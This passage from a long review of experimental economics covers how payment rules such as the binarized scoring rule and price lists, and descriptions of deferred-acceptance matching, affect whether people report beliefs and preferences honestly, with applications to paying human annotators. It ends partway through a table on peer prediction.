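Some participants may also have misreported because they did not care about tiny losses. Each guess had only a 1-in-15 chance of being one of the two that counted, so the 8-cent penalty for a report 10 points off came to about half a cent on average. Small stakes alone cannot be the cause, because the group with no numbers faced the same stakes and was much more honest. Unlike that group, participants who saw the numbers could work out that a false report would cost them almost nothing, and some may then have stopped trying to be accurate.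 An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the numbers and making the prize much larger for some participants.

Paying in money instead of chances does not avoid the problem. Danz and colleagues tested the older quadratic rule online with 60 participants who saw the payoffs and 60 who did not. When the stated chance was not 50 percent, 39.2 percent of reports were false among those who saw the payoffs, compared with 25.6 percent among those who did not. These participants did not have to combine one lottery with another, so the tempting trade between the two outcomes seems able to cause some false reports by itself.

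Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias toward the center, but only by reanalyzing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with a target of 140 participants but ended up with 8, too few to settle anything. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon agrees with the Pittsburgh results. According to 190researchblog, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, it found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than asking people without paying for accuracy. Other researchers have since found little misreporting under the same rule, so the Pittsburgh rates are not typical of every experiment that uses it.

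### When the instructions changed the conclusion

Danz and colleagues reviewed about 30 papers that used the binarized rule and found that 70 percent gave participants some numerical information about the incentives. To see whether such information could affect a real finding, they repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition. The original study found that men were more willing than women to enter a tournament, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the difference.

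The new participants, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took part online. They added pairs of two-digit numbers for two minutes, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer and the others nothing. They then chose how to be paid for a third round. At the end they stated the chances that they had ranked first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, and could win $4 under a version of the binarized rule for four outcomes.

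Everyone read that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but only one group saw the formula and the resulting chances. The instructions for both groups used the even report, which puts 25 percent on each of the four ranks, as an example of a valid answer. Participants in the group that saw the formula could also tell that this report guaranteed them a 62.5 percent chance of winning, whatever the true rank.

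The two groups led to different conclusions. These are the gaps between men and women who performed equally well:

| | Without numbers | With numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How much less likely women thought they were to have ranked first | 15 points | 4 points |
| How much less likely women were to enter the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| The same gap in entry after accounting for confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

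A researcher who ran only the version without numbers would have confirmed the original study. One who ran only the version with numbers would have found no clear difference in confidence and concluded that confidence did not help explain why fewer women competed.

A pull to center can produce both changes. Suppose that a share α of participants report the even answer regardless of what they believe, and the rest are honest. If the true gap in confidence is δ, the measured gap shrinks to

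(1 − α) × δ

If the true gap were 15 points and half the participants reported the even answer, the researcher would measure a gap of only 7.5 points. The reports would also account poorly for confidence, so a difference in entry that comes from confidence would look like a difference in taste for competition. In the group without numbers, men's beliefs were further from even than women's, so men had more room to move toward the middle. In the group with numbers, men's reports moved toward the middle.

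The groups were small: 74 participants did not get the numbers and 68 did. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, only about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, so chance could have produced much of it. Participants chose whether to compete before they read anything about the binarized rule, so chance must also explain at least part of the difference between the entry gaps when they are not adjusted for confidence.

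Two other results support the researchers' explanation. First, they simulated how the reports from the group without numbers would change under the bias measured in the urn experiment. When they made the bias stronger for more extreme beliefs, as it had been with the urns, the confidence gap fell from 15 points to about 8. Second, in a separate study of 263 people, Recalde and Vesterlund used the original, simpler question, which pays participants for naming their rank correctly and gives them no way to hedge. Women were again less confident, and accounting for confidence reduced the gap in tournament entry from 28 points to 19.

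Danz and colleagues also tried to correct the reports from the group with numbers by replacing the most even reports with predictions based on the other participants, but the estimated confidence gap was still only 4 to 6 points. They could not distinguish a participant who believed that all four ranks were equally likely from one who had chosen the safe answer.

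## Later experiments that found little misreporting

A participant who reports 50 percent may believe it or may be making a safe bet. To find out which, the economists Healy and Kagel of Ohio State University had participants answer in pairs and discuss each answer in a chat window. Their study, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found that most people reported known probabilities correctly whether or not they saw how the payments worked. Most also stayed honest under a rule that paid them to exaggerate. Healy and Kagel have so far presented the experiment only in slides, and some counts differ between versions.

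### A list of simple choices

Healy and Kagel compared the binarized scoring rule with a price list. Suppose a participant believes there is an 80 percent chance that the computer has picked a red jar. She sees 100 rows, each offering a choice between a bet on red and a lottery. These are five of them:

| Row | Option A | Option B | Better option at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if red | 1% chance of $8 | A |
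| 70 | $8 if red | 70% chance of $8 | A |
| 80 | $8 if red | 80% chance of $8 | Equally good |
| 90 | $8 if red | 90% chance of $8 | B |
| 100 | $8 if red | 100% chance of $8 | B |

She names the last row in which she wants the bet, and the experimenter takes that row number as her probability. The computer then picks a row at random and gives her the option she chose in that row. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure from the card experiments, with a bet in place of the card and chances of a prize in place of dollars. If her true probability is 80% and she says 70, she gets the lottery in rows 71 to 79, where the bet was better. If she says 90, she keeps the bet in rows 81 to 90, where the lottery was better.

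Let p be her belief and q her report, both as fractions. She holds the bet in a share q of the rows. In the rest she holds lotteries whose average chance is about (1 + q)/2. Her overall chance of winning is therefore

qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2

As with the binarized rule, her report affects her chance of winning only through its squared distance from her belief. The penalty is half as large, so a report 10 points off lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point instead of one.

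In return, the list requires weaker assumptions about her. Under the binarized rule, each report gives her one chance of winning if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and to find the best report she must weight each chance by her own belief. With the list, she can take one row at a time and decide whether she prefers the bet or the lottery. The theory assumes only that she prefers one set of choices to another if it is better in some rows and worse in none. Someone who treats every 80 percent chance as if it were 70 can still answer honestly, as long as she distorts the bet and the lottery in the same way. Healy and Kagel prove that, under a consistency condition, anyone who satisfies the binarized rule's assumption also satisfies the list's, but the reverse need not hold.

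Healy and Greg Leo have also designed a list that keeps the weaker assumption and restores the full penalty. Its rows run only from 50 to 100, and each row adds a third option, a bet against red.

### What the pairs wrote to each other

Healy and Kagel ran their sessions over Zoom. They assigned 122 people to the price list, 122 to the binarized rule and 63 to a version without information about the incentives. Everyone answered eleven questions alone and eleven with a partner, for $12 and a possible $8 bonus. Partners had to enter the same number before they could move on.

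Two questions had obvious answers. One asked for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, and the other asked for the chance that a coin lands heads. The table gives the percentage of correct reports.

| Question | Price list | Binarized rule | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% jar, alone | 91.7 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| 60% jar, in pairs | 94.8 | 100 | 96.4 |
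| Coin, alone | 91.5 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| Coin, in pairs | 98.3 | 93.1 | 100 |

On two easy questions, error rates were below 10 percent except among individuals who answered the coin question under the binarized rule. A pull to center can't explain those errors, because the correct answer, 50, is the center. The chats suggest that some of them weren't misreports. In one pair, a participant insisted that heads is always more likely, and the two compromised on 55. A third easy question, about the median payout of a spinner, produced many more errors, apparently because people were unsure what a median is.

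Two coders independently read the chats for signs that a pair had tried out reports to see how their chances changed, or had departed from a belief they had just stated. Under the binarized rule, 16 of 61 pairs tried out reports, 8 departed from a stated belief, and 6 of these did both. Under the price list, the counts were 3, 3 and 1, also out of 61. None of the 31 pairs without information did either. Healy's class notes, updated in March 2026, give lower counts for the binarized rule, with 10 pairs trying out reports and 1 departing from a stated belief.

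Healy and Kagel describe this as very little evidence of manipulation. That is fair if one counts answers, because only 4 of 244 answers to easy questions under the binarized rule showed either sign of manipulation. But 18 of the 61 pairs showed a sign at least once, compared with 5 under the price list. Most of these cases involved hard or subjective questions, and pairs seemed to use the calculator when they had no idea what to answer.

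On a question about whether other students knew the capital of Australia, one pair started at 90 percent but reported 100 after noticing that it showed a higher chance of winning. That chance rose only from 55.4 to 55.9 percent, and only if the more likely outcome occurred. If the other outcome occurred, their chance fell from about 15 percent to 6. Another pair noticed that reports near 50 made the two chances more equal, but still chose 85. Both pairs responded to the payoffs, but neither moved toward the middle.

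The chats do not show every pair's reasoning, because a pair can agree on a number without explaining it. One pair answered 75 percent to the coin question and typed nothing.

Hiding the incentives was not clearly better. Individuals who were not told the incentives did better on the coin and slightly worse on the jar than those under the binarized rule. Results on harder questions were also mixed. When pairs had to state the mean payout of a spinner with three slices, 17.9 percent of those without information were wrong, compared with 45.7 percent under the binarized rule. When they had to update a probability after seeing one marble, 73.1 percent were wrong without information and 59.5 percent under the binarized rule.

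In earlier slides, with about half as many participants, Healy and Kagel had concluded that hiding the incentives worked best on easy questions and worst on hard ones. The gap on the coin question was then 21 points among individuals. With more data it shrank to 9 points, about twice its standard error, so details of the rule may still have distracted a few people.

### Honest reports under a rule that punishes them

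Healy and Kagel gave another 60 people a rule designed to reward misreporting. A report of q won the prize with probability q if the event happened and 1 − q if it didn't. This linear rule would have paid the annotator to say 100 when she believed 80. With the 60 percent jar, an honest report wins 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a report of 100 wins 60 percent. Participants used the same kind of screen as in the binarized version, and nobody told them which report was best.

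Among individuals, 89.8 percent still reported 60. Six people gave another number, and only two said 100. Every pair answered correctly. On the coin question, the share of individuals who answered correctly fell to 79.7 percent, but this is a weaker test because someone who believes the probability is 50 percent wins half the time under the linear rule whatever she reports.

About 90 percent of people gave the right answer for the jar when honesty cost them money, 92 percent when they knew nothing about the incentives, and 97 percent when honesty paid best. Differences this small could be due to chance. An experimenter who had run only the binarized version might have credited the formula with the 97 percent, although nearly all of those people would probably have been honest without it.

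Healy and Kagel attribute the honesty to an apparent aversion to lying, but inattention explains it at least as well. Of the 30 pairs under the linear rule, 26 neither experimented with the payoffs nor departed from a stated belief, and people who don't notice that a lie would be profitable will report honestly even if they have no aversion to lying. A few people did notice. On the median question, one participant pointed out that changing the report from 60 to 100 would raise the pair's chance from 52 to 60 percent, and the partner agreed.

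They also had little to gain. Eight percentage points of an $8 prize is 64 cents, or about 3 cents per answer if each of the 22 answers was equally likely to decide the bonus. Higher stakes or more practice could change the result. Nelson and Bessler's participants learned to exploit an improper rule over many rounds, and an annotator who labels thousands of answers has much more time to discover what pays. A payment rule also has little effect when the honest answer is the easiest one to give, as it is when participants only have to read off 12 marbles out of 20, but an annotator's questions take work.

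### Why Pittsburgh looked different

Danz and colleagues found false reports in more than half of cases when participants saw the payoffs and the stated chance was not 50 percent. Agyeah and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and confirmed the center bias, which makes a statistical error an unlikely explanation. But a reanalysis uses the same people and screens, so it can't show whether another design would have produced the same bias.

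The two designs differed in several ways:

| | Pittsburgh | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Zoom |
| How people answered | Clicked on a slider | Typed a number |
| Known chances | 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80% | 50 and 60% |
| Cost of a 10-point error under the binarized rule | 1 percentage point | Half a percentage point |
| Questions | Ten rounds of the same task | Eleven different questions |

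Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider, which could lead to inexact answers, and the small print showing the true probability might explain why Pittsburgh participants made more errors even without seeing any payoffs. At a stated chance of 50 percent, about 24 percent of their reports were false in the version without payoff numbers, compared with 6 percent at Ohio State. But imprecise clicking can't explain the effect of the payoffs, because both Pittsburgh groups used the same slider and the false reports missed by 17 points on average. Healy and Kagel also suspect, more plausibly, that the payment information distracted participants, who saw one chance rise and the other fall each time they moved the marker.

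The temptation to misreport also depends on the known chances. Under the Pittsburgh payoffs, a person who reports 70 instead of 80 gains three times as much in the unlikely case as she loses in the likely one. Reporting 50 instead of 60 gains her 11 points or loses her 9, which is much less tempting. People who rarely misreport at 60 percent could therefore still misreport often at 80, and the Ohio State questions did not include chances of 20 or 80 percent, where the Pittsburgh bias was strongest.

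Healy and Kagel ran a follow-up study on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, with about 100 US adults in each of five groups. Two groups saw the payoffs of the price list or the binarized rule while they decided, two read about them only in the instructions, and the fifth got no information. People also typed their answers, and the researchers again scaled the binarized rule to match the price list's average payment. They concluded that the Pittsburgh results are sensitive to the interface.

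According to Healy's notes, 86 percent of those who saw the binarized payoffs on the decision screen passed a comprehension test, compared with 95 percent of those who read about them only in the instructions. He and Kagel now recommend the price list, with the details in the instructions and a statement that honesty maximizes expected earnings. They changed too much for an exact replication of the Pittsburgh study, so they ask people not to say that it failed to replicate, and their comparison with it can't show which change made the difference.

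### Paying for accuracy or just paying

If people report honestly without a payment formula, an employer could pay them a flat fee instead. Burdea and Woon (2021) tested this in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* with 470 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group earned 20 cents for each part of the task whatever they reported. The other two groups could win 40 cents per part, one under the binarized rule and the other under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for probabilities. All three groups used a slider. Burdea and Woon explained both rules in words and kept numerical detail to a minimum because of the Pittsburgh results.

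| | Flat fee | Binarized rule | Becker-DeGroot-Marschak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole study | 703 seconds | 907 seconds | 880 seconds |
| Perceived difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 3.60 |
| Known probabilities reported exactly | 59.5% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Average error | 11.3 points | 11.3 points | 12.8 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People seemed to struggle most with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version, getting only 47 percent of its comprehension questions right on the first attempt, compared with 73 percent for the binarized rule. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions were not identical. Still, a procedure that assumes less about people's preferences can be harder for them to follow. Burdea and Woon described the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version with a random number rather than a list of choices. They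 thought a list might make it easier to understand, although two earlier studies had found no significant difference between the formats.

Skill with numbers mattered far more than the payment rule. With a flat fee, people who did badly on a short probability test were about 43 percentage points less likely to report a known probability exactly. The incentive rules did seem to help people without a college degree. In Burdea and Woon's statistical model, the binarized rule raised accuracy among attentive people in this group by about 10 points if they were good with numbers, with no estimated gain if they were bad with numbers.

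Incentives also changed answers to questions that required some thought. When people had to say how sure they were of political and historical facts, the binarized rule reduced the share of answers at exactly 50 percent by 8.5 percentage points compared with the flat fee, and raised the share on the correct side of 50 by about 9 points. This is the opposite of a pull to center. Burdea and Woon explain that the incentive encouraged people to work out a belief when they would otherwise have clicked on the middle. An employer who wants careful judgments might find that worth paying for, even if the formula doesn't make people more honest.

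The same two researchers and a colleague later reported less favorable results. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that both rules took more time and effort than simply asking, and that neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version also reduced accuracy, but by less, and people who were good at reasoning about probability made fewer errors under it. That skill did not help under the binarized rule. According to 190researchblog, people who found the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

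### Honest reports that follow the question

A person's report can also differ from her belief even when she is trying to be truthful. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, told 104 people in Fribourg how likely each urn was to be selected, showed them a ball from the selected urn, and asked for the chance that the ball came from urn A. Everyone faced the binarized rule and knew that accuracy paid best, but nobody saw the payoffs. One version had two urns, A and B. In the other, Zihlmann split urn B into two identical urns, B and C, without changing the chance of A. The average report for A was 50.0 percent with two urns and 45.6 percent with three.

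Zihlmann's explanation is that people partly rely on a default that gives every option an equal share. If b is a person's belief, d the default and α the weight on the default, the report is

(1 − α) × b + α × d

Splitting the urn lowered the default from 50 to 33.3 percent. Reports fell by about a quarter of that amount, so he estimated α, the weight that reports give to the default, at 0.26. At that weight, someone who believed the probability was 80 percent would report about 72 percent with two urns and 68 percent with three.

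The effect was larger when 101 people estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. Those who divided 100 percent among all four ranks gave themselves a 22 percent chance of ranking first, on average. Those who divided it only between ranking first and not ranking first gave themselves 38 percent. A researcher would have found overconfidence only with the second question, although the incentives were the same. Zihlmann found shifts in the same direction among sports bettors and in a German central bank survey about inflation.

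He also proposes subtracting the estimated default from each report. In the urn task, this correction moved about 80 percent of reports closer to the correct probability or left them equally close, though it did not clearly reduce the average error. It uses one α for everyone, so it moves the reports of people who never relied on the default further from their beliefs.

Zihlmann says he isn't accusing people of dishonesty, but he still thinks incentives are necessary to secure honest reports. His default can't explain the main Pittsburgh result, because participants there who saw no payoffs faced the same two urns and rarely erred toward 50 when they only had to repeat a stated chance. The default is more relevant to judgments that people have to work out, such as an annotator's comparison of two long answers.

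### Disagreements about facts and about screens

Much of the dispute between the Pittsburgh and Ohio State researchers is about how to display the payoffs. Danz and colleagues showed that one display makes people less honest, and Healy and Kagel showed that another does little harm at the probabilities they tested, so both findings can be true. In both experiments, though, people who saw the binarized rule's payoffs did not report known probabilities clearly more honestly than people who didn't, which weakens the case for the rule.

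The evidence conflicts on whether people distort their reports on purpose. Some Pittsburgh participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50 to secure a 75 percent chance, while the Ohio State chats that Healy and Kagel read contain little such reasoning. But the people in those chats mostly told the truth, and their screens may have made misreporting less tempting.

The results of the online studies also differ on whether the binarized rule makes people less accurate than they would be without incentives. Burdea and Woon found no difference in the first study and larger errors under the rule in the second. Neither result supports using the rule to improve reports of known probabilities, but the first leaves open the possibility that it helps when a good answer takes effort.

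Nobody has yet given pairs of participants the Pittsburgh slider, told them that the chance of red is 80 percent, and read the discussions of pairs who answer 70.

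## Knowing how a matching procedure works without knowing that truth pays

In the scoring experiments, a false report usually cost people a few cents, so it was hard to tell confusion from indifference. Medical graduates in the United States have their careers at stake when they apply for hospital training programs (residencies). They rank the programs they want, the programs rank them, and a computer assigns the places through a procedure called deferred acceptance. The procedure is strategyproof for applicants, meaning that an honest ranking is best whatever everyone else does, but many people still misrank. In one experiment, most participants learned to work out the procedure's results by hand, but few realized that an honest ranking was best for them.

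### How deferred acceptance works

Gale and Shapley published the procedure in 1962. The version that favors applicants has three steps:

1. Each applicant applies to the program she ranks first.
2. Each program compares its new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next program on her list. Step 2 then repeats until no program rejects anyone.

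Acceptances become final only at the end. Suppose three applicants compete for three programs with one place each:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
| Cara | Lake | City | Hill |
| City | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| Lake | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Cara |

Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cara applies to Lake. City ranks Ben above Ana, so it holds Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to Lake, which ranks her above Cara and rejects Cara. Cara applies to City, which ranks her above Ben and rejects Ben. Ben applies to Hill, which has a free place. Ana ends up at Lake, Ben at Hill and Cara at City.

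Ana lost nothing by ranking City first, because Lake had accepted Cara only tentatively. Under another common procedure, immediate acceptance, every acceptance is final. Lake would have given its place to Cara in the first round, and Ana would have ended up at Hill. She would have done better to rank Lake first.

If she uses that cautious strategy under deferred acceptance, it can hurt her but can't help her. With the rankings in the table, she gets Lake either way. But if Ben had ranked Hill first, she would have gotten City by ranking honestly and Lake by ranking cautiously.

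An honest ranking is always best for Ana because everyone else's rankings determine which programs she can get, and the procedure gives her whichever of those she ranked highest. Here she can get Lake or Hill, but no ranking she submits will get her City. Ranking honestly therefore gets her whichever of Lake and Hill she prefers.

It is harder to prove that applicants can never do better under deferred acceptance by misreporting their preferences. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, note that the original proofs merited publication in mathematics and operations research journals, and that teachers still set them as exercises for doctoral students. An applicant who has only watched a demonstration of the procedure could easily fail to see that truthful reporting is the best strategy.

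The guarantee covers applicants but not programs. It also weakens when the rules limit how many programs an applicant can list. She may then have a reason to leave out a program that is unlikely to accept her, but she still has no reason to rank the programs she does list differently from her true preferences.

### Misranking in laboratories and real matches

Experimenters can count misrankings by paying participants a different amount for each school. Chen and Sönmez did this in 2006. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that 56 to 72 percent of the participants ranked schools honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with 14 to 28 percent under immediate acceptance.

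Many of the honest participants may not have understood why honesty was best. In 2021 Guillen and Veszteg tested a reversed version of deferred acceptance, in which people did best by listing schools from worst to best. Only 16 percent did so, while 68 percent listed schools in order of preference in the ordinary version, where that was the best strategy. Many people seem to list schools in order of preference by default, much as most participants at Ohio State reported honestly under a rule that paid them to exaggerate.

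Outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't know what applicants want. But some real matches let applicants list the same program with and without a scholarship. Anyone who ranks the version without the scholarship higher has almost certainly made a mistake. In matches in Israel, Australia and Hungary, 17 to 35 percent of applicants whose lists could reveal this mistake made it.

Most of these mistakes were harmless, because the applicant would not have won the scholarship anyway. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that at most 8 percent of them cost the applicant anything in Israel, and at most about 20 percent in the other two countries. The average loss from a costly mistake was more than $5,000 in Israel and more than $3,000 in Hungary. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2016), in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, warn that misranking overall may be much more common, since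 researchers cannot see when an applicant has put her second choice first.

Surveys of medical students also suggest misranking. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) found that 17 percent of surveyed applicants in the residency match said their list differed from their true preferences, although only 5 percent gave strategic reasons. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 63 percent of 140 students at one medical school expected their perceived competitiveness to influence their ranking at least moderately.

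The most direct evidence comes from *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018), which recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools shortly after the deadline for the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary programs, worth gift cards of $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, under the same procedure they had just used in the real match. Even so, 23.3 percent did not list all five in order of value.

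Students who misranked earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Low test scores in the task explain part of that gap, because students who had them both earned less and misranked more. The researchers had assigned those scores at random, so a weak position seems to cause misranking by itself. The misranking rate was 28.6 percent in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0 percent in the second-highest. Among students who admitted to misranking in the real match, 33.0 percent also misranked in the experiment, compared with 22.6 percent of the others.

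Some applicants may be following a strategy that suits immediate acceptance, as Ana would if she put Lake first. Their mistake would resemble that of the sellers who thought they were in a first-price auction. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider this explanation natural but know of no study whose main goal was to test it.

Others may understand the procedure but misrank to avoid disappointment. *School Choice and Loss Aversion* shows that misranking can be the best choice for someone who suffers enough from falling short of her expectations. Rees-Jones and Skowronek looked for this motive by asking a random half of the students where they expected to match and reminding them of their answers before they ranked, but this made no difference. Distrust of the organizers cannot explain much either, since 97.3 percent of the students trusted them to run the procedure honestly.

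### Five descriptions of one procedure

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested whether better descriptions would help. The 542 participants were 287 Cornell students in a laboratory and 255 Americans recruited on Prolific and supervised by video call. In each round, a participant competed against three computerized players for four prizes worth between nothing and 99 cents. She saw what each prize was worth to her and which players had priority for it, but not how the other players had ranked the prizes.

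The researchers randomly gave each person one of five descriptions:

- Traditional: the steps of deferred acceptance, with practice in carrying them out on screen
- Menu with calculation: how the computer uses the other players' rankings to find the prizes she can get, and the fact that she receives the one she ranked highest
- Menu only: the same two stages, without the details of the calculation
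- Textbook: a statement that the prize she gets from any ranking is at least as high on that ranking as the prize any other ranking would get her
- Minimal: a general remark that the procedure tries to give people prizes they ranked highly

All five groups answered practice questions, but nobody received advice on how to rank. Everyone then played the same ten paid rounds and answered the same eighteen questions, earning a bonus for correct answers.

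The menu descriptions come from *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023). In a menu description, other people's reports determine which options you can get, and you receive the one that is best according to your own report. Anyone who accepts those two facts can see in one step that reporting honestly is best. Every strategyproof procedure can be described this way. For example, the seller of the $2 card faces a menu of two items, the card and the drawn price, and her asking price determines which she gets.

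For deferred acceptance, the menu is awkward to calculate in full. The computer sets the participant aside and runs the procedure backward, with prizes applying to the other three players. She can then get the prize that nobody holds, or any prize for which she has higher priority than its holder.

The next table gives the results in percent. The test had thirteen abstract questions about what different rankings could lead to and five practical ones about how to earn the most.

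| Description | Average test score | Abstract questions | Practical questions | People scoring at least 75 | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 56 | 68 | 25 | 11 | 56 |
| Menu with calculation | 58 | 68 | 32 | 16 | 50 |
| Menu only | 71 | 81 | 46 | 43 | 59 |
| Textbook | 62 | 75 | 27 | 22 | 53 |
| Minimal | 54 | 67 | 19 | 5 | 48 |
| Random answers | 47 | 46 | 50 | | 4 |

The traditional training taught most participants how the procedure works. In the last exercise, 76 percent worked out the whole allocation without a mistake on their first attempt, and another 8 percent did so on their second. Yet participants scored only 56 percent on the test, while people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure scored 54 percent. Even among those with perfect training scores, only about a quarter scored 75 percent or more on the test.

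The menu-only group did much better, at 71 percent, compared with 62 for the textbook-definition group. Both had an advantage over the traditional group because their practice questions resembled the test. But the two groups answered nearly identical practice questions, so the gap between them is good evidence that the menu wording itself helped.

Adding the calculation removed most of the benefit. Only 44 percent of the participants given the calculation completed every stage of the last exercise at the first attempt, and Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that the details obscured the important part. With the menu-only description, the average score was 80 percent at Cornell but 62 percent on Prolific. An employer who recruits annotators online should probably expect a score closer to the one on Prolific.

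### The threshold between understanding and behavior

Better descriptions improved people's knowledge much more than they changed their behavior. The share of honest rankings ranged only from 48 percent with the minimal description to 59 percent with the menu alone. The researchers made the best prize hard to win to tempt people to strategize, so these rates are not estimates for real matches.

Participants also had little chance to learn from experience. The most common misranking swapped the two most valuable prizes, which usually did not lower their winnings, and participants saw only which prize they had won. Only the menu-only group clearly improved, from 56 percent honest rankings in the first five rounds to 63 percent in the last five.

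The differences between individuals were much larger. People who scored below about 75 percent on the test ranked honestly in 46 percent of rounds on average, and within that range a higher score made little difference. People who scored above that level ranked honestly in 83 percent of rounds on average, and most scores above roughly 75 to 80 percent went with honest rankings in 80 to 100 percent of rounds. Someone who understood the procedure but feared disappointment could score well and still misrank, but high scorers mostly ranked honestly, so this motive was probably uncommon among them.

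This correlation across people does not show that teaching them caused them to rank honestly. The researchers randomized only which description people received, not how well they understood it. Careful people may both learn more and rank honestly for other reasons. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for education, reasoning ability and attention, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. They also had not planned this analysis in advance.

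Another explanation is possible because participants took the test after the ten rounds. Someone who had ranked honestly out of habit might then have been more inclined to agree that people should rank honestly.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a rough check. Suppose lifting a person over the threshold raised her rate of honest ranking by 37 percentage points, the difference between 46% and 83%. The menu-only group had 32 percentage points more people above the threshold than the traditional group, so its rate of honest ranking should have been about 12 points higher. The actual difference was 3 points, with a standard error of about 4.

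A similar calculation by Gonczarowski and colleagues predicts a difference of at most 14 points from the minimal group. The actual difference was 11, which fits much better. Neither comparison is precise, but the smaller difference is a reason to doubt that people who are taught to pass the test will behave like those who would have passed it anyway. Some of the people who reached the threshold because of the menu description may already have been ranking honestly.

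### Practical questions predict behavior better

In one abstract question, participants imagined submitting the ranking B, A, C, D and receiving C, and had to say whether the ranking A, B, C, D could have won them A. The correct answer is no, because they would have received C only if neither B nor A was available to them. The practical questions covered, for example, whether a person who wants to earn the most should sometimes rank her most valuable prize second, or should take the priorities into account.

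People did worse on the practical questions than they would have by guessing, and the difference was significant in every group except the menu-only one. More than half of the traditional group got all five wrong. These participants seem to have believed that the procedure rewards strategy, since people with no opinion would have gotten about half right.

Practical scores also predicted behavior much better. Alone, they accounted for 22 percent of the variation in how often people ranked honestly, compared with 3 percent for abstract scores. Each additional correct practical answer went with a rate of honest ranking about 8 percentage points higher. Once the researchers took practical scores into account, abstract scores added almost nothing on average.

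Abstract understanding may still be a step toward practical understanding. People who did well on the practical questions averaged 83 percent on the abstract ones, but people who scored at least 90 percent on the abstract questions averaged only 47 percent on the practical ones. Abstract understanding also seemed to matter for honest ranking. Among the 82 people who got two or three practical questions right, those with abstract scores above 90 percent ranked honestly in 80 percent of rounds, and the rest did so in 49 percent.

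The practical questions' advantage may come partly from their wording, which is close to asking people what they have just done. The questions still reveal a mistake that a calculation exercise would miss. An employer who only checks whether annotators can compute their payment may approve people who believe that exaggerating earns them more.

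## Paying raters for how well they predict other raters

Under deferred acceptance, Ana does best by ranking honestly even if everyone else misranks. An employer who pays for opinions usually can't offer that guarantee. If nobody can check whether an AI-written answer is misleading, the employer can only compare one annotator's report with the others', so how much she earns by being honest depends on what they report. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 payment rules for this situation and found only weak evidence that they make people more truthful. He mainly blames their complexity, because he thinks incentives have no effect on people who don't understand how their reports determine their rewards.

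### From agreement to peer prediction

The simplest rule pays two raters when they agree. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game on this idea, in which two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label. The weakness, Lehmann points out, is that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Suppose an annotator spots a misleading claim in an AI-written answer and expects 40 percent of other raters to spot it too. If she gets paid for agreeing with another rater, she can expect to earn the payment 40 percent of the time by calling the answer misleading and 60 percent of the time by keeping quiet.

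Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a rater according to how her report relates to other raters' reports, but without simply paying for a match. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe it as a bet on what another rater will say:

1. The employer works out what each answer implies about the other raters. Suppose people who notice the claim expect 40 percent of the others to say "yes, misleading", and people who don't notice it expect 20 percent.
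2. The annotator answers yes or no, and the employer converts her answer into the matching prediction.
3. The employer picks another rater at random and applies a proper scoring rule to the prediction.

With the binarized rule from earlier, her chances of winning a prize are:

| Her answer | If the other rater says yes | If the other rater says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (a 40% prediction) | 64% | 84% |
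| No (a 20% prediction) | 36% | 96% |

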